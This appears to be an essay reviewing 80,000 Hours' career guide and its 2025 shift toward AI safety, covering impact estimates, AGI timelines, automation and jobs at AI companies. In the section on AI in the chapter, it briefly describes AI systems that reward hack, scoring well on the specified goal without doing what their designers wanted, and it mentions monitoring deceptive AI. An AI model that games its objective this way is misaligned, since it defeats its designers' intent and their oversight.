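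Even taken at face value, the figures favour only senior posts. A 2% improvement on $700,000 is worth $14,000 a year, about a ninth of Jeff's donation. On $142 million it is worth $2.8 million, but federal money may do much less good per dollar than a donation. In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan quotes MacAskill's rule of thumb that a pound can do a hundred times more good in a poor country than in a rich one. If the $2.8 million went to domestic programmes, it would do about as much good as $28,000 of well-chosen aid. Most of that discount would not apply to an official who improved foreign aid or pandemic prevention.

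Most federal employees never reach the senior service. 80,000 Hours estimated in *Working in US AI policy* that someone working in Washington would spend an average of 6% of their career in the senior service, or about two and a half years out of 40.

### Kelsey and the power to say no

Kelsey's influence came from reviewing drugs, not from controlling a budget. A pharmacologist, she joined the US Food and Drug Administration in 1960 and within a month had her first drug to review, thalidomide. The manufacturer put her under considerable pressure, but she insisted on more rigorous tests. Thalidomide caused birth defects in more than 10,000 children around the world, only 17 of them born in the United States.

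Her case is better evidence than Turing's or Zhdanov's because we can compare it with what happened in other countries. They allowed the drug, so it is quite plausible that another American reviewer would have done the same, though nobody knows how many of her colleagues would have held out as she did.

Federal employees told 80,000 Hours that they had more often done good by stopping unintentionally harmful policies than by making remarkably good things happen. Most of the mid-level and senior staff it spoke to could describe a time they had a large positive effect. 80,000 Hours hadn't checked these stories, and many of the civil servants it talks to don't feel they have much influence.

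A careless reviewer in Kelsey's post could have done as much harm as she prevented. Todd warned in 2016 that anyone who promotes worse policies than their replacement would have could do great damage, and more as they rise. A large budget is therefore a reason to take a post only if the candidate would spend it better than the next one would. *Policy and political skills* advises readers to have a clear "edge", such as specialist knowledge. In 2026 Todd also recommended taking actions that look good, or at least neutral, from many perspectives, and being especially careful about anything irreversible.

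### Whether a few people achieve most

Todd's case for research and communication depends heavily on the idea that a few people in a field produce most of its results. The 2016 and 2023 editions quote a 1988 study by Dean Simonton, who found that the top 10% produce about half of all contributions and the bottom 50% only 15%.

| Group | Share of people | Share of contributions | Output relative to the average |
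|---|---|---|---|
| Top tenth | 10% | 50% | 5 times |
| Next four tenths | 40% | 35% | 0.9 times |
| Bottom half | 50% | 15% | 0.3 times |

One person told 80,000 Hours, for its case study of biomedical research, that a good researcher "can cover the ground of five", which fits the top row. The figures give less support to the advice about the top 25%, because a researcher in the top quarter but outside the top tenth is in the upper part of the middle group, which as a whole produces slightly less than average.

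Simonton's figures describe work that people had already done, but a reader choosing a career needs a prediction. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one prize, the top 0.1% of players win all the money, though every ticket had the same chance. Max Daniel and Todd drew this distinction in their review of the research, *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021). They found that in past results, the top 1% accounted for 4% to over 80% of the total in fields with a heavy-tailed distribution, where a few cases make up a large part of the whole. Among cooks, mail carriers and people in similar jobs, the figure was 3–3.7%.

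They found much less evidence that anyone could identify the top performers beforehand. The best evidence came from science, where past citations predict future citations and prizes, and from mathematics, where scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later success. In other fields, they knew of traits that correlate with good performance, such as general mental ability, but not whether these traits could identify a small group far ahead of the rest. Their best guess was that large, predictable differences are common in complex work whose results can grow almost without limit. They called this debatable and finished a little less confident than they had started.

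The top 1% of successful authors stay on the *New York Times* bestseller list more than 25 times as long as the median author in that group, but one reader of the review doubted that they were 25 times as talented, because someone with a slight advantage can win most of the market. Citations work similarly, so a funder who backs the second-best scientist may lose very little, even if the best one gets most of the citations. Success can sometimes be predicted, at least well enough to sort good prospects from hopeless ones. Another reader described a Canadian programme that rated inventions in advance, where 55% of those with the highest rating succeeded commercially and none of those with the lowest did.

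In 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd concluded that even a small improvement in fit may justify changing path in fields such as science, where performance is partly predictable. Moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply a person's expected output several times. This is sensible advice for someone who already has publications or exam results, but a student with neither will learn more from trying some research than from estimating a percentile.

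Turing, Zhdanov and Kelsey are selective examples, as Landsteiner was. Todd complained on EconTalk that a lot of careers advice rests on stories of successful people, but the chapter also includes many such stories. To estimate the odds of such success, one would also have to count the mathematicians, lobbyists and drug reviewers who achieved nothing unusual. In the case of AI policy, 80,000 Hours has acknowledged that it expects the median person to have little social impact.

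### Who can follow the advice

Ozy Brennan's review of the new edition, *Finding your passion and altruism* (2026), argues that if a few people do have most of the impact, a guide for everyone may contain little that most people can use. 80,000 Hours had paid Brennan to comment on drafts of the book. Brennan thinks 99% of people need only the chapter on doing good in any job, which covers donating, voting and speaking up for important causes. The rest of the book is for people choosing between research, policy and other demanding paths.

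Brennan thinks intelligence matters most for having a large impact, followed by something like determination. Some people will study machine learning papers alone for twelve hours a day, while others give up after twenty minutes, and Brennan has seen little evidence that people can make themselves into the other kind. Most readers therefore won't be able to take most of the advice, often for reasons a CV wouldn't show.

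Brennan nevertheless defends the way 80,000 Hours targets its advice, arguing that the decisions of people with the most potential matter most and that those people face harder choices. A label restricting the book to graduates of elite universities would miss many of them, since some very effective people have odd CVs, and it would include some Harvard graduates who are incompetent.

The 99% is Brennan's impression, and nobody has measured it. The defence also implies that if 80,000 Hours can't tell in advance which readers the advice suits, many readers can't tell either, and some will spend years finding out that it didn't suit them. Todd's answer in 2026 is that people should compare their own options and not compare themselves with others. That is fair, but someone who will never be an exceptional researcher still needs to know whether an ordinary research career would do more good than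 earning an ordinary salary and donating regularly, and the chapter barely covers that.

### Systemic change

Srinivasan raised a different objection in her review of MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*. She complained that it ignored the deep causes of global misery, including debt, imperialism, war and the exploitation of labour. In her view, effective altruism tries to understand power only to align itself with it, and so leaves the world as it is.

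One of Srinivasan's examples is a calculation MacAskill made for an Oxford student of politics, philosophy and economics who was considering a political career. He put the chance that such a student would enter Parliament at one in thirty and the expected value of trying at £8 million, which implies about £240 million if the student succeeded. Srinivasan doubted that anyone with less conventional ambitions would get the same approval. Calculating the value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary would require estimating how likely an unrecognisably different society is and how valuable it would be.

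Srinivasan conceded that nothing in principle stops effective altruists from supporting a revolution if it would do the most good, and that some had begun to campaign on factory farming and immigration. *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, a post on the movement's forum, called her review some of the most thoughtful criticism from an outsider in some time, and noted that her world view differed from that of most members.

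The chapter also partly answers Srinivasan's criticism, because Todd doesn't exclude political movements. His examples include Rosa Parks, whose refusal to give up her bus seat led to a boycott and a Supreme Court ruling against segregation, and the suffrage campaigner Susan B. Anthony. The 2026 edition mentions a foundation that paid for the campaign for same-sex marriage in the United States. But Todd could recognise these movements because they had already won, and his numerical estimates for politics use the budgets of existing institutions. Srinivasan is right that this method favours conventional careers. This doesn't show that radical careers are better, since a revolution whose effects nobody can estimate may also go badly.

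The headline claim of Current Affairs' *Defective Altruism* (2022) is that socialism is the most effective altruism, which still accepts effectiveness as the test. In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (2026), the philosopher Alice Crary rejects that test. She argues that many injustices are visible only to people who know the history of the institutions behind them, so an abstract comparison of outcomes will miss them, however careful it is. She proposes keeping private money out of journalism, politics and education, and protecting universities. A graduate could build a career on either proposal, but would still have to choose between them.

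## The move toward AI safety and the objections to it

80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its most pressing problem since 2016, but it didn't turn most of its new effort toward AI until 2025. Todd then revised the guide for readers who may see AI transform their work within a decade. The chapter on which careers help the most people has changed less than the organisation's strategy or the guide as a whole.

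### AI in the chapter itself

In 2016 the chapter's main examples were people like Turing and Jeff, the Google engineer. The 2023 edition mentioned information security and added the story of Neel Nanda, who had moved into AI safety research (work on keeping advanced AI from causing a catastrophe). The 2026 edition leaves out Nanda's story.

Most of the 2026 references to AI are brief. 80,000 Hours says research could provide faster vaccines and better ways to monitor deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and that only governments can make a treaty with China on deploying AI. It also uses AI to warn ambitious readers. Todd thinks people who pursue one objective too aggressively end up like AI systems that "reward hack", which score well on the goal their designers specified without doing what the designers wanted. The longer stories are still mostly about other causes, such as smallpox, thalidomide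 and lead paint.

The larger changes are in part five of the book, on the most pressing problems, and part eight, on the skills likely to be most useful in future. In *Finding your passion and altruism*, Brennan calls the new guide "significantly more AI-forward" and recommends part eight even to readers with no interest in doing good. Todd told the 80,000 Hours Podcast in May 2026 that the book's frameworks should work for anyone, whatever their view on causes, and that his own best guesses take up relatively little of it. That is true of this chapter but less true of the advice on how long to train, which depends on how soon AI transforms the economy.

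### What changed in 2025

In March 2025 the organisation and its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, published *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The organisation thought AI companies might plausibly build it by 2030, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It also wanted to influence AGI's development before governments settled the laws and norms.

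Two weeks later Bowerman described the tentative plans for each programme.

| Programme | Before | Plan in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast | About 40% of main episodes on AI over two years | About 80% |
| Website | New articles on a range of problems | New articles only on topics relevant to AI; older ones stay online, less prominently |
| One-on-one advice | People interested in the top problems, especially AI | Much the same, with a higher bar for those not mainly interested in AI |
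| Job board | Jobs across several causes | A higher bar for jobs outside AI, and more automated selection of them |
| Headhunting | Focused on AI | No change |

The organisation counted work on pandemics or nuclear weapons as relevant where it would help the arrival of AGI go better. It went ahead with the book because it had a publisher, the text was nearly ready, and publishing it would reach more people. That probably helps explain why a guide published a year after the shift still has so many examples from other causes.

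### The argument, premise by premise

The case for the shift assumes that AGI may come soon, that the stakes are enormous, that too few people work on the risks, and that 80,000 Hours' readers can help.

David Mathers, a commenter on the announcement, criticized the evidence for short timelines. 80,000 Hours had cited a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus of when AGI would arrive, but a system could meet the forecast question's definition of AGI by passing a few tests and assembling a complicated model car. None of these tasks took days or weeks. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre proxy and said he had included it to show how far forecasts had moved. According to his colleague Cody Fenwick, the forecast date moved from about 2057 to 2030 in three years. A shift that large suggests that progress surprised the forecasters, even if the question isn't really about AGI.

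By May 2026 Todd had stronger evidence. He said AI was already very good at software tasks lasting several hours, and cited an estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic of a 60% chance that AI will automate its own research and development by the end of 2028. Todd also noted that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for three years, and extrapolated from this to something like AGI in three or four years. He put that revenue at $10 billion or so, which would reach $10 trillion a year after three more years of such growth, roughly a third of the US economy. For the trend to continue that long, AI would have to be doing a vast amount of the world's work. Todd accepts that growth could slow as computing power becomes harder to add.

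People who already took AI seriously disagreed about the second premise, which concerns the stakes. Zach Groff, who works on AI full-time, argued that ranking extinction risks above every other cause seems to require longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Arden Koehler, who runs the organisation's website, thought the risk was high enough to justify the priority without extreme views, though it might require some concern for future people.

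Much of this disagreement is about probabilities that nobody can measure. Suppose a $1 billion programme lowered the chance of extinction by one in 10,000. Even if we count only the eight billion people alive today, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each, which is cheaper than GiveWell's best charities. If the reduction were one in a million, each life would cost $125,000.

Few commenters disputed that AI safety needed more people, though Todd expects AI to become less neglected over time. Some doubted that more people would help. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller saw no credible path to safe AGI and wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign to shut down its development. Koehler replied that the new strategy included working out how a pause might happen, but that she was less pessimistic than Miller about safety and more pessimistic about persuading the world to stop. Another commenter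 thought most attempts to influence AGI would have basically chaotic effects. Fenwick disagreed but admitted that some well-meant work could make things worse.

Todd's case that readers can help relies partly on jobs outside technical research. In *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (2026), 80,000 Hours' summary of the podcast interview, he says organisations badly need people in operations, communications and policy, and that newcomers can get such jobs within a couple of months. But Jess Whittlestone, his example of a successful move, took a longer route. She studied philosophy and worked on evidence-based policy before turning to AI, and eventually led AI policy at a British think tank. Applicants who have competed with hundreds of others may also find Todd's estimate of a couple of months optimistic.

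### Whether 80,000 Hours should have narrowed its focus

Some of the strongest objections came from people who accepted most of the argument. Groff also thought AI was probably the top problem, but he didn't want a central organisation to commit entirely to one cause. Another commenter, Rockwell, was excited by the new direction but wanted 80,000 Hours to pursue it under a different name, because newer groups couldn't quickly replace a careers service that people had come to trust over 13 years.

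Noah Birnbaum, a student organiser at the University of Chicago, expected his group to stop sending newcomers to 80,000 Hours for advice. Romain Barbe, who managed the guide's French translation, said he would have skipped a site about AI careers when he was first looking for ways to do good. He found the broader site, came to see extinction risks as a priority, and gave the largest share of his donations to AI the year before. If many people follow his path, a narrower site could send fewer people into AI safety.

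Koehler conceded the audience might shrink, though she hoped the more urgent message would attract older people the previous one had missed. She thought a smaller audience was worth accepting because careers differ so much in impact. The staff had considered a separate website (she floated the name "10,000 Hours"), but building one would take time they didn't think they had. They also felt the existing site didn't convey how urgent they believed the problem was.

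Nanda, the AI safety researcher from the 2023 guide, defended the advisers on this point in the discussion. He wrote that if they had strong views about where their advice led, it was far better to be honest than to give "the mere appearance of openness". He is right about honesty, but an adviser can be open about favouring AI and still help someone plan a career in global health. The decision to stop researching other careers needed a separate justification, and limited staff time was a better one than honesty.

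### Planning a career when AGI may be close

The organisation's name assumes a 40-year career. Some people have joked that Todd should have called the book "8,000 Hours", or four years of full-time work. He answers that a short window makes the choice of career matter more. He also told EconTalk that a career is a series of next steps, so nobody needs to plan all 40 years at once.

Todd uses three scenarios for AI progress. In the fastest, AI automates AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows by about 2030. In a slower one, bottlenecks delay the automation of AI research until the early 2030s. In the third, current methods could stop producing advances, leading to a plateau of perhaps several decades. The longer AGI takes to arrive, the more useful it is to build skills and explore options.

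Some people argue that everyone should act as if the fastest scenario were true, since the world would be least prepared for it. Todd thinks this suits established professionals better than students, who might not have graduated by 2029. He guesses that someone with ten years in government could help 10 or even 100 times as much as a new graduate. Assuming the lower figure, and that help is equally valuable now and later, the graduate should train if there is more than a 10% chance that the work will still matter in ten years. If help now is five times as valuable, the chance has to exceed 50%.

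He suggests aiming for the year when a person's rising ability crosses the falling leverage of work on AI. More precisely, if impact is ability multiplied by leverage, waiting raises impact as long as the percentage growth in ability more than offsets the percentage fall in leverage. Someone whose ability grows by 30% a year while leverage drops by 20% would have 4% more impact by waiting another year (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04). Once their growth slows to 20%, waiting would reduce their impact by 4%. Few people could estimate either rate, but the calculation shows why a student and a senior official should plan differently.

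### Readers who doubt short timelines

Brennan recommends the book without reservation to people who expect transformative AI before 2035 and are unsure what to do. Brennan also recommends it to people who doubt that timeline but want an ambitious career doing good, and advises them to keep the broader principles and adapt the specific recommendations to their own beliefs.

That adjustment is fairly easy in this chapter, because comparing problems, contribution and fit doesn't require a date for AGI. A reader who doubts that AGI is close might choose a different problem and, by Todd's own reasoning, spend longer building skills. Finding up-to-date information will be harder. Barbe remarked that the guide's advice on other causes wouldn't have time to go out of date if AGI came as soon as 80,000 Hours expected, but a reader who expects AGI later would also expect that advice to become outdated.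 The 2025 announcement suggested alternatives, including Probably Good for general advice and Animal Advocacy Careers for animal welfare work.

### Whether AI will take the recommended jobs

Todd answers that automating part of a job often raises its pay and the number of people doing it, at least at first. Radiologists spend about a third of their time analysing images, which AI can do well, yet their employment has risen and they earn around $500,000 a year in the United States. If AI halved the time spent on images, a radiologist would finish the same work in five-sixths of the hours, a productivity gain of 20%. Hospitals might respond by ordering more scans.

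Cash machines halved the number of staff each bank branch needed, but this made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and the number of tellers rose for 20 years. It then fell when smartphones brought online banking. Todd expects many jobs to follow this pattern, with people moving into work that is automated later. He also cites a model by Epoch AI, a research group, in which wages rise tenfold even after AGI and then crash once companies have fully adopted the technology. If 1% of tasks always needed a person, wages could keep rising.

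Todd advises people to look for work that needs social skills or messy judgement, or that makes AI systems more useful. By that standard, managing organisations and working in government look safer than much of research. He takes seriously the possibility that AI will soon do AI research, so a student who starts a long doctorate to become a safety researcher risks finishing after AI can do the work. A software engineer who plans to donate mostly in later life may lose the salary before then.

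Pay and employment figures, such as radiologists' salaries, are also poor measures of whether a job will still do good. A researcher might keep a well-paid post after AI becomes able to do the work almost as well, and their counterfactual impact would then be small.

### Jobs at AI companies

Miller also accused 80,000 Hours of doing a lot of harm by encouraging talented young people to join AI companies and improve their safety culture from within. He said the companies hired them, used them to look responsible and kept racing. Koehler's reply dealt with pausing AI and did not address this charge.

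The job board had already caused a similar argument. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who works on the forum LessWrong, called on 80,000 Hours to remove OpenAI from the board because he had lost trust in the company. Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied that listing a job didn't mean endorsing the employer, and that the board now carried only OpenAI jobs directly concerned with safety or security. In its 2025 announcement, 80,000 Hours gave AI companies as an example of places where staff could do "a large amount of accidental harm" and needed to keep a steady focus on doing good, but it didn't tell people to avoid working there.

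In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) that key remaining staff publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Shortly before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team to join the independent evaluator METR. He wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety.

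In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, addressed the people still working at those companies. He granted that they have far more information and resources than outsiders, but argued that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the AI race enough and sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejected the argument that each company, or the United States, must win the race because its rivals would be worse. He invited researchers to join efforts like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

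Bengio was recruiting, but whether he is right depends on what safety staff change by staying. Leaving could do harm if they stop dangerous releases that their replacements would allow, but they would do more good elsewhere if their work mainly helps the company release models faster. The resignations show that some insiders had lost confidence in the companies, but not what would have happened if they had stayed. Those who stayed and endorsed the warning could still speak from inside knowledge.

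When discussing harmful jobs, Todd cites Oskar Schindler, who ran a munitions factory for the Nazis and used the earnings to save hundreds of Jews. He tells readers they are probably not Schindler. He wrote his rule against harmful jobs with earning to give in mind, but it applies just as well to a safety researcher who thinks their employer is endangering everyone. The rule is less helpful to a researcher who believes the safety work itself is right and only the AI race around it is reckless.
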